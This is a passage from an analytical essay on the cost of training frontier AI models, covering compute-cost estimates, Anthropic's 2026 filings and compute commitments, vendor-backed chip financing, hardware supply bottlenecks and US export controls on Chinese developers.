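Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *R* is the number of operations one chip can perform per second at full speed, *u* is utilization, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and *p* is the price of renting one chip for an hour. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the fraction gives chip-hours.

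Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market, can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.35 \times 3600} \approx 80 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At $2 an hour, that comes to $160 million. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 37,000 chips.

The result depends heavily on utilization and price. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. For reinforcement learning they assume only 5% to 20%, because the model spends much of that stage writing answers, which leaves more of each chip idle. (Their appendix uses an even lower range, 1% to 10%.)

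| Utilization | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |
| 5% | 562 million | $843 million | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

Two runs with the same number of operations can therefore have very different costs. Suppose that a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations go to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest to pretraining at 35%. The run then takes 120 million chip-hours and costs about $240 million, nearly half of it for reinforcement learning. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, cost estimates based on operation counts will be too low.

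Developers can also make a run cheaper by using 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 16-bit ones, at some loss of precision. Denain and Wu put the H800's 8-bit speed at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would reduce the cost of the 10²⁶ run from $160 million to $105 million. Newer chips also do more work per dollar. The formula can distinguish a $100 million run from a $1 billion one, but it can't give a precise cost for a model whose developer keeps the details secret.

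### How much compute Claude models used

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave outsiders a rare check on their estimates of training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that many used considerably fewer. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

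Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments and synthetic data, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

"Most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, some of the earlier Opus models must have used less.

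The disclosure therefore affects some outside estimates more than others. For example, *my picture of the present in ai* estimated that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, assuming a cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100 chips ran for three months at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers. That run would take about 430 million chip-hours and cost $860 million at $2 per chip-hour. The estimate could still be right, because Mythos may be one of the exceptions.

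Nesov had guessed that training the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with 8-bit numbers, on about 50,000 H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that it took half as many chips, using 16-bit numbers. Each chip performs about half as many operations a second in that format, so the estimated total falls to a quarter, or about 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate of chip-hours, which are what a developer pays for, falls only by half.

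It is also becoming harder to say which training run produced a model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5, 机器之心 reports. This suggests that Anthropic got most of the improvement from further training of much the same pretrained model. Nesov similarly suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, its cost depends on whether one includes the original run or counts only the additional training.

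Kaplan's statement also leaves out unreleased models. His charts included three, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A cost estimate based only on released models would omit what Anthropic spent on training these three.

### Laws that count operations

According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model and place additional safety obligations on developers of models above it. If some of the most capable models fall below the threshold, it no longer separates frontier models from the rest. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding it in a single training run.

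Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. A run of that size costs about $16 million by the formula above. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, each spent more than that on their final training runs in a year, so a threshold that low could cover companies well behind the frontier. Restricting it to large developers would exclude many of them.

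Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If developers use better algorithms to limit the size of their training runs, fewer models will cross that threshold than projected, even if just as many reach the expected capabilities.

Under Plan A, a proposed international agreement, countries would publish their algorithmic advances and monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN worries that as dangerous models need less compute, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. That would take tens of thousands of chips running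 for months, which is far more than a hobbyist could get but much easier to hide than the clusters the largest developers use.

### R&D compute and the share that goes to final runs

The table gives Denain and Wu's estimate of the share of each company's R&D compute that went to final runs, and the sum that share implies.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
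|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the formula above to estimate the cost of each company's released models. Because a company spends the money some months before it releases a model, they compared each period's spending with the models released in a period one quarter later. When a company released both a base model and a version with further training, they counted the base model's compute only once.

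The uncertainty range comes from running the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization, price and any unknown operation counts. Each run used the same price and utilization for every model. Drawing separate values for each model would have given a narrower range, because high and low guesses would have partly cancelled out. Across the ranges assumed for pretraining, the most expensive combination of price and utilization costs almost five times as much as the cheapest.

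MiniMax's share depends mainly on the video generator Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $18 million to train, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (6.4% to 23.5%). This is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but couldn't remove the research behind them. The apparent difference between MiniMax and the other two companies could therefore come from a poor estimate of Hailuo's cost. Z.ai's reported R&D compute includes only what it paid outside suppliers, so if it also used its own machines, its true share is lower than 12.3%.

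Kaplan's disclosure is another reason to treat OpenAI's 9.6% as approximate, because it showed that outsiders had overestimated the compute used in Anthropic's runs. Outsiders can estimate compute fairly well for MiniMax and Z.ai because those companies publish most of their models, which OpenAI does not. If outsiders also overestimated OpenAI's final runs, those runs used less than 9.6% of its R&D compute.

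Despite these uncertainties, the final run is clearly only a small part of what it costs to be a frontier developer. At OpenAI's ratio, a developer that spent $160 million on final runs would spend about $1.5 billion on other R&D compute.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known confusion between these costs began in December 2024, when DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model. The company wrote that training had taken 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many people nevertheless took the figure as the full cost of building a rival to ChatGPT. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value.

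DeepSeek's figure is plausible for a final run. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that averages 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, or 22% of the H800's peak speed with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek mostly used. That percentage is well within the range Denain and Wu assume.

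DeepSeek's $6 million figure covered only its final training run, so it should not have been compared with American companies' total budgets, which ran to billions. Amodei gave a fairer comparison in January 2025, when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, which was impressive but much less astonishing than the first comparison suggested.

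SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million cost of its training run. The true ratio could be quite different, because the estimate relied on outside information and DeepSeek shared computers with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. But a company still needs access to the chips before it can do such a run.

DeepSeek reported an even smaller figure, $294,000 for training R1, in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. This covered only the training that turned V3's base model into R1. A developer starting from nothing would also have had to pay to train the base model, bringing the total to about $5.9 million before the cost of experiments. The figure does show how cheaply a developer could add reasoning ability to a good model it already had.

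### The price of the hardware

If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, the 37,000 chips needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $1.5 billion. If they lose 30% of their value in a year, they would lose about $110 million during the run. The developer therefore needs access to hardware worth more than ten times the value lost during the run.

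The cluster in the Mythos estimate would cost more. At the same assumed price, its 200,000 chips would cost $8 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80% of the cost of a data center, so the complete site would cost about $10 billion. That is half the price of a $20 billion fab, and equipment makes up a similar share of the cost of both.

A leading developer has more than one such cluster. *my picture of the present in ai* put each company's total capacity in late 2025 at one to two gigawatts, including the chips that serve customers. At the same ratio of chips to power, that would equal 670,000 to 1.3 million H100s, which would cost $27 billion to $53 billion to buy. A large developer's fleet therefore already costs more than a single fab, though it also earns money from customers while the company trains its next model.

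Anthropic, like MiniMax, has mostly rented its hardware. Tully reports that its capital spending was $482 million in the first half of 2026, which gives a capital intensity of about 3%, compared with around 35% for TSMC. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX bought most of the machines, and Anthropic paid to use them through its computing bills, which came to 55% of its revenue.

That accounting difference may shrink. Anthropic has begun a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide and run the buildings while Anthropic buys or leases the equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts rent under the five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. The program will probably raise Anthropic's capital intensity, even if the company uses no more chips than it would have rented.

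### What the companies' accounts contain

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, gives a detailed view of a frontier developer's costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute made up just over half of the company's operating costs, and its operating loss was $693 million.

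Anthropic's widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion is almost useless for measuring the cost of AI, because most of it came from convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though Anthropic pays out no cash.

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in an updated filing on November 2, according to Fortune. It attributed its return to a loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. A developer with too little capacity under long-term contracts may have to pay a high price for more.

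Anthropic's compute expense includes both training new models and serving customers, as Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out. It therefore can't be read as the cost of developing Claude. Epoch AI separated the two for 2025, and for two Chinese companies:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | R&D share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
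| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' own accounts. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu give almost the same sum but for a period three months longer, so one of the periods is probably wrong. Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative. It based them on The Information's reporting of company projections from December 2025, and inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion.

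Small developers have few customers, so nearly all their compute goes to research. Comparing total computing bills would therefore exaggerate how much more a large developer spends on making models. On R&D compute alone, Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much per month as MiniMax and about 11 times as much as Z.ai.

The split is less certain for 2026. If Anthropic had already reached the even division that Amodei expects in the long run, it would have spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute in six months, more than in all of 2025. If final runs took a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they would have cost about $450 million, nearly three times the price of a 10²⁶ run. That would fit Kaplan's statement, but both assumptions could easily be wrong.

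OpenAI spends more than Anthropic, though its accounts are less accessible. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 statement public, and the Financial Times verified it. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These figures don't show how much OpenAI spent on research, but even a modest share of those costs would far exceed the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai.

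SpaceX said in a filing that it was training its model Grok 5 at a data center called Colossus II while renting some of the capacity there and at another site to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost of those sites is a poor measure of the cost of Grok, because part of the capacity SpaceX built is used to train and serve a rival's models.

Staff are the other large expense. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) broke down the development costs of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47% to 67%, research staff for 29% to 49%, and energy for 2% to 6%. In 2025, MiniMax spent about a third as much on staff as on R&D compute, and Z.ai about two-fifths as much. These ratios are at or below the bottom of the range implied by the older study, even though they include all employees, not just research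 staff. Lower pay in China may explain part of this, but compute also seems to be taking a growing share of spending.

### Commitments that run for years

Journalists have given several totals for Anthropic's future computing bills. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion. Of this, $417 billion is for contracts that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, and the rest is for capacity available between 2028 and 2031. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts, and Parekh counts about $800 billion across all the company's partners. The figure in the November filing was about $895 billion. The totals probably differ because they include different contracts and leases, and because Anthropic was still signing new ones in the autumn.

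Anthropic's payments will be uneven, but $895 billion spread evenly over ten years would be about $90 billion a year. That is four times its annualized compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 and more than its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic can't cancel about 70% ($441 billion) of the $630 billion in commitments that Tully counts, even if it doesn't need the capacity. By contrast, its first agreements with SpaceX, from May 2026, require it to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or roughly $45 billion, but either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave after paying less than $4 billion more. Later deals raised the SpaceX total to as much as $120.5 billion.

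A flexible contract protects the developer from paying for chips it doesn't need, but it also lets the supplier take the chips back. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own needs first. Anthropic may therefore prefer a firm commitment over the option to leave cheaply. A chipmaker has less choice, because it can't end its commitment to a fab on 90 days' notice once the fab is built.

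### How fast training costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final training runs grew 2.4-fold a year (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). They studied 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. When they used cloud rental prices instead of hardware depreciation, estimated costs grew 2.6-fold a year and were about twice as high on average.

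Their projection that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 implies about $420 million in 2026. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs $160 million at the rental prices used above, or about $80 million by their main method if rental prices still give twice the cost. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were therefore far below the trend. But the trend is for the largest models, and the same conversion reduces the $860 million estimate for Mythos to about $430 million, close to the projected $420 million. The cost of the largest runs may have kept rising at the old rate while developers learned to make frontier models with much smaller runs.

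Companies' total computing bills have grown faster. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose nearly fourfold, from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the same period of 2026. Some of this growth came from serving more customers, so it can't be compared directly with the growth in the cost of final training runs.

Anthropic's next frontier model could test the trend. Its pretraining has been delayed until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. On H800 chips, at 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $2.4 billion to rent, or about $1.2 billion by Cottier and colleagues' main method. Newer chips should make it cheaper, so even a run 15 times larger than those for most of the 2026 Claude models might cost less than $1 billion.

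## Whether capital and chip supply shut out new AI developers

The main obstacle for new AI developers may be a shortage of chips rather than a lack of money. A final training run costs far less than a leading-edge fab, which suggests that AI is easier to enter on cost alone. But the run needs tens of thousands of chips from such fabs, and a few large companies have reserved much of the supply years ahead, though new fabs could relieve the shortage.

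### The two activities side by side

The AI column assumes a run of 10²⁶ operations on about 37,000 H100-class chips over 90 days.

| | Leading-edge chip fabrication | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Sum needed to enter | About $20 billion for one fab, plus process development (over $30 billion in all for Rapidus) | About $160 million to rent the chips for one run, or $1.5 billion to buy them; about $1.7 billion of R&D compute if the final run takes the same share as at OpenAI in 2024 |
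| Spending relative to revenue | 35% (TSMC's capital spending) | 55% (Anthropic's compute expense) |
| Time to build | 2 to 3 years, then 1 to 2 more to reach full production | 1 to 2 years for a data center; none for a cluster that exists and is free |
| Useful life of equipment | About 5 years in the accounts, often much longer in use | About 5 years, judging by Anthropic's chip leases |
| Can a newcomer rent capacity? | It can buy a foundry's output but not control of the process | Yes, by the hour or for several years |
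| Resale value | Other fabs will buy many of the machines, but nobody refunds the process development | Owners can sell chips or rent them out, though the chips may lose 30% of their value a year |
| Critical suppliers | One for EUV machines, a handful for most other kinds | Four main chip designers, one dominant foundry, three memory makers |

AI clusters and chipmaking machines are depreciated over similar periods, but the machines tend to stay useful longer because a foundry can convert many of them for newer nodes. If a $1.5 billion cluster loses 30% of its value each year, it is worth about $250 million after five years. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to replace it or rent newer chips.

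AI developers have more choice of supplier than chipmakers do. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a poor offer from one does not stop its work. But the choice is narrower than it appears, because TSMC manufactures nearly all of these companies' leading AI chips.

### Two ratios that measure different things

TSMC (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion, 12% more than in the first quarter, which must therefore have brought in about $35.9 billion. Its capital spending in those quarters was $15.7 billion and $11.1 billion. For the first half of 2026,

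$$\frac{\text{capital spending}}{\text{revenue}} = \frac{15.7 + 11.1}{40.2 + 35.9} \approx 35\%$$

The research company Sacra gives Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense as $18.808 billion for the first nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.945 billion for the first half. On revenue of $16.3 billion,

$$\frac{\text{compute expense}}{\text{revenue}} = \frac{8.945}{16.3} \approx 55\%$$

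TSMC's spending buys buildings and machines that it will use for years, while Anthropic's expense pays for computing it has already used, including electricity, wear and tear on its suppliers' equipment, and the suppliers' profit. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that AI is 50% more capital-intensive than chipmaking.

TSMC's capital spending can be roughly converted into an expense for comparison with Anthropic's computing bill. It averaged about $34 billion a year from 2023 to 2025. If TSMC writes off that amount each year, the charge for half a year is $17 billion, or 22% of first-half revenue. Anthropic's computing takes a much larger share of its revenue, 55%, but that figure includes electricity and suppliers' margins, which the 22% excludes.

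Anthropic's ratio also changes quickly. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives it as 160% for 2025. It then fell below 58% before rising to that level in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the first-half compute bill went on serving customers. Research, training and other uses therefore took at least 37% of revenue in that half.

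### Renting a cluster and buying a foundry's output

Nvidia has bought chips from TSMC for decades, but a company can't learn to run a fab by buying chips. A foundry's customers never see most of the process settings or learn how its engineers raised the yield.

A developer that rents a cluster still does the skilled work itself: choosing the data, writing the training code and watching the run for faults. It keeps the weights and what it learned when the lease ends, and can train its next model on another provider's machines. The equivalent in chipmaking would be a newcomer renting an empty leading-edge fab for three months and running its own process there. TSMC's talks about using part of Terafab come closest to this, but the tenant would be the world's most experienced chipmaker.

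Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). AI developers can evidently reach the frontier with rented hardware, whereas every leading-edge chipmaker runs its own fabs.

Developers who rent chips pay the cloud provider's profit margin. Epoch AI thinks Google may get computing from its own chips for less than half of what a cloud customer pays for Nvidia's. At the growth rate used earlier for effective compute, about 14-fold a year, a twofold cost advantage equals roughly three months of growth. Cloud providers may also be their customers' rivals. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could learn about its business and computing needs and use that knowledge to compete with it.

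Low rental prices also usually require a long contract. SemiAnalysis reported in an August 2025 survey that customers who signed for years paid about $1.30 an hour for an H100. Renting 37,000 H100s for three years at that price costs about $1.3 billion, eight times the $160 million cost of a 90-day run at $2 an hour. A newcomer can either pay the higher hourly price and risk losing its chips, or commit more than $1 billion before it knows whether its first model will sell.

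### Capacity that others have already reserved

Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and reserves buildings before choosing the chips to put in them. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its computing power and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. A newcomer that starts looking when it is ready to train will therefore find many of the best sites taken.

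*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the investor site AIStockWire, lists signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI has $730 billion, Anthropic $672 billion, and Microsoft, in third place, $71 billion. The list exaggerates how much of the world's future computing the top two have taken, because it counts contracts at their maximum value and includes only computing bought from other companies, which leaves out the data centers that Google and Meta build for themselves.

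Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Other capacity may never arrive, because $213.8 billion of arrangements depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or can be ended by one side (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this spending before October 2027.

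Capacity can also return to the market. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the 90-day notice clauses in Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX take effect in January and March 2027. The agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so ending them would release a large amount of computing capacity, although another large developer would probably get the first chance to take it.

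Buyers who can pay can get short-term computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought about $5 billion of it, half its compute bill. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. Anthropic's filing does not give the premium, but we can guess at it from the accounts. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. At the second-quarter ratio, third-quarter compute would have cost about $1.7 billion less. If the whole difference came from higher prices, Anthropic paid about 50% extra for the short-term capacity. Some of the difference may have come from additional research, so the premium could be smaller.

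At a 50% premium, the 90-day run costs $240 million instead of $160 million. The increase would strain a small company but would not stop a well-funded one. Finding 37,000 connected chips in one place at short notice may be harder than paying for them.

### How Anthropic financed its chips and data centers

Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. The financing works as follows:

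1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this transaction, borrows from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. Blackstone and several banks also take part.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so that the debt never greatly exceeds the equipment that secures it.
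4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different protection.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
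|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get that $15 billion, Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion.

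The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this amount as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

The buildings have separate financing. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. A company called Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a sum towards the debt. The $3.2 billion loan there still carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because Google's support begins only when each building's lease does, so lenders bear some risk of delays before then.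 Google's support applies to the whole loan, so there is no unsupported portion whose rate could be compared.

In this kind of vendor-supported financing, suppliers use their good credit to back a loan to a customer whose purchases benefit them. Broadcom and Google put up little of the money but carry much of the risk. A foundry's customers sometimes pay in advance for capacity, but a new chipmaker would struggle to raise a similar loan because a fab whose manufacturing process is only partly tuned is poor collateral.

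Under another agreement, Broadcom gives Anthropic credit directly by accepting up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports an interest rate of 9%, or 13% for notes issued during a breach of the terms. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, so at 9% a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

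### Whether a newcomer could borrow on such terms

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Anthropic arranged much of its debt before its revenue soared in 2026, so lenders were relying on growth that had not yet happened. They also accepted $4.5 billion of risk that Broadcom did not guarantee.

This is good evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about newcomers. Anthropic had annualized revenue of almost $9 billion and one of the world's best models, yet 87% of the chip debt still needed a guarantee. Suppliers also attach conditions that favor established developers, such as revenue targets that a company with no sales would miss. According to Zinner, Anthropic can draw up to $20 billion from Google only if it meets revenue targets and other conditions, and up to $15 billion from Amazon as it reaches milestones for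 computing capacity.

The interest rate itself matters less than one might expect. If a borrower repays a loan *P* in *n* equal yearly payments at interest rate *r*, each payment is

$$P \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

For the $1.5 billion cluster over five years, this gives $354 million a year at 5.75% and $381 million at 8.5%. Even at 15%, the payment is $447 million, about a quarter more than at 5.75%. Most of each payment goes on the chips, because they lose value so quickly. A guarantee therefore helps a newcomer mainly by making someone willing to lend at all.

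Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028 for frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. That would cost roughly $690 billion at the price of the first transaction. Few suppliers can support commitments of this size, and they have good reason to prefer customers who order gigawatts of chips. A newcomer might get support for a smaller order, but it would compete for the same lenders and chips.

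Established developers also have large cash reserves. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. A newcomer probably couldn't match these sums, but it wouldn't need to if it aimed to build one good model rather than serve a billion customers. MiniMax, for example, spent $142 million on all its R&D compute over nine months.

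### From wafer to working cluster

Every developer, new or established, depends on the same production sequence. TSMC prints processors on leading-edge wafers. Memory makers stack thin layers of DRAM into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. A packaging plant joins processors and memory stacks on a shared base, and a data center supplies power and cooling. The stage with the least capacity limits output. If TSMC made enough processors for a million finished units but there was only enough memory for 800,000, the other 200,000 processors would sit unused until more memory was available.

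Wafers cost little compared with the finished cluster. If a wafer costs $20,000 to process and yields 42 usable AI processors, the 37,000 chips in the example need about 880 wafers, which would cost $18 million to process, or around 1% of the $1.5 billion purchase price. TSMC's costs could double and barely change a newcomer's budget, but a lack of capacity at TSMC can delay every chip.

In July 2026 TSMC was adding 3nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and shifting production between nodes to make more wafers. High-performance computing, which includes AI, already brought in 66% of its revenue. 张 reports that in October the company announced another 3nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, and brought its second Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027. Much of the added supply is therefore one to two years away.

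Memory is scarce for similar reasons. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, which needs roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix and Micron had both sold their 2026 output by the end of 2025. Long-standing customers order first, which puts a new chip designer at a disadvantage. An AI developer that rents finished machines doesn't need its own allocation of memory, but it pays higher rent because of the shortage.

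Advanced packaging can also delay production. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he believed no other company could do this. TSMC is developing packages nine and 14 times as large as that printable area. Larger packages hold more processors and memory, but one bad joint can waste all of them, much as one faulty step can ruin a chip.

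The 37,000 chips in the example and their servers draw about 54 megawatts, less than 3% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A newcomer could house them in a small part of one large site. Power is a greater problem for the leading developers. Anthropic has signed some power and data center agreements that last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. If AI demand collapsed, Anthropic could owe money for electricity long after the chips were obsolete.

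Sources disagree about which shortage is worst. According to Global Data Center Hub, power limits Anthropic most, while cloud companies told TSMC that they were shorter of chips than of power. Both could be right, since a company can lack chips for this year's data center and also lack a power connection for the one it wants in 2028.

The overall shortage has raised the price of renting AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 and identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. That increase is far too small to shut out every newcomer, but prices may understate the problem because a supplier with too few chips can reserve them for its largest customers instead of raising the price until smaller ones drop out.

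### Export controls and what Chinese developers train on

Chinese developers face US export controls, a barrier unrelated to economies of scale. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This is a handicap in training, where thousands of chips must constantly share results. The government banned the H800 a year later, and Nvidia introduced the H20, which has fast memory but only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed, so it is much better suited to serving models than to training them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 250,000 H20s, compared with 37,000 H100s at the same utilization.

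US policy has since changed several times, so a Chinese developer planning a cluster two years ahead cannot know which chips it will be able to buy. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider H200 licenses case by case.

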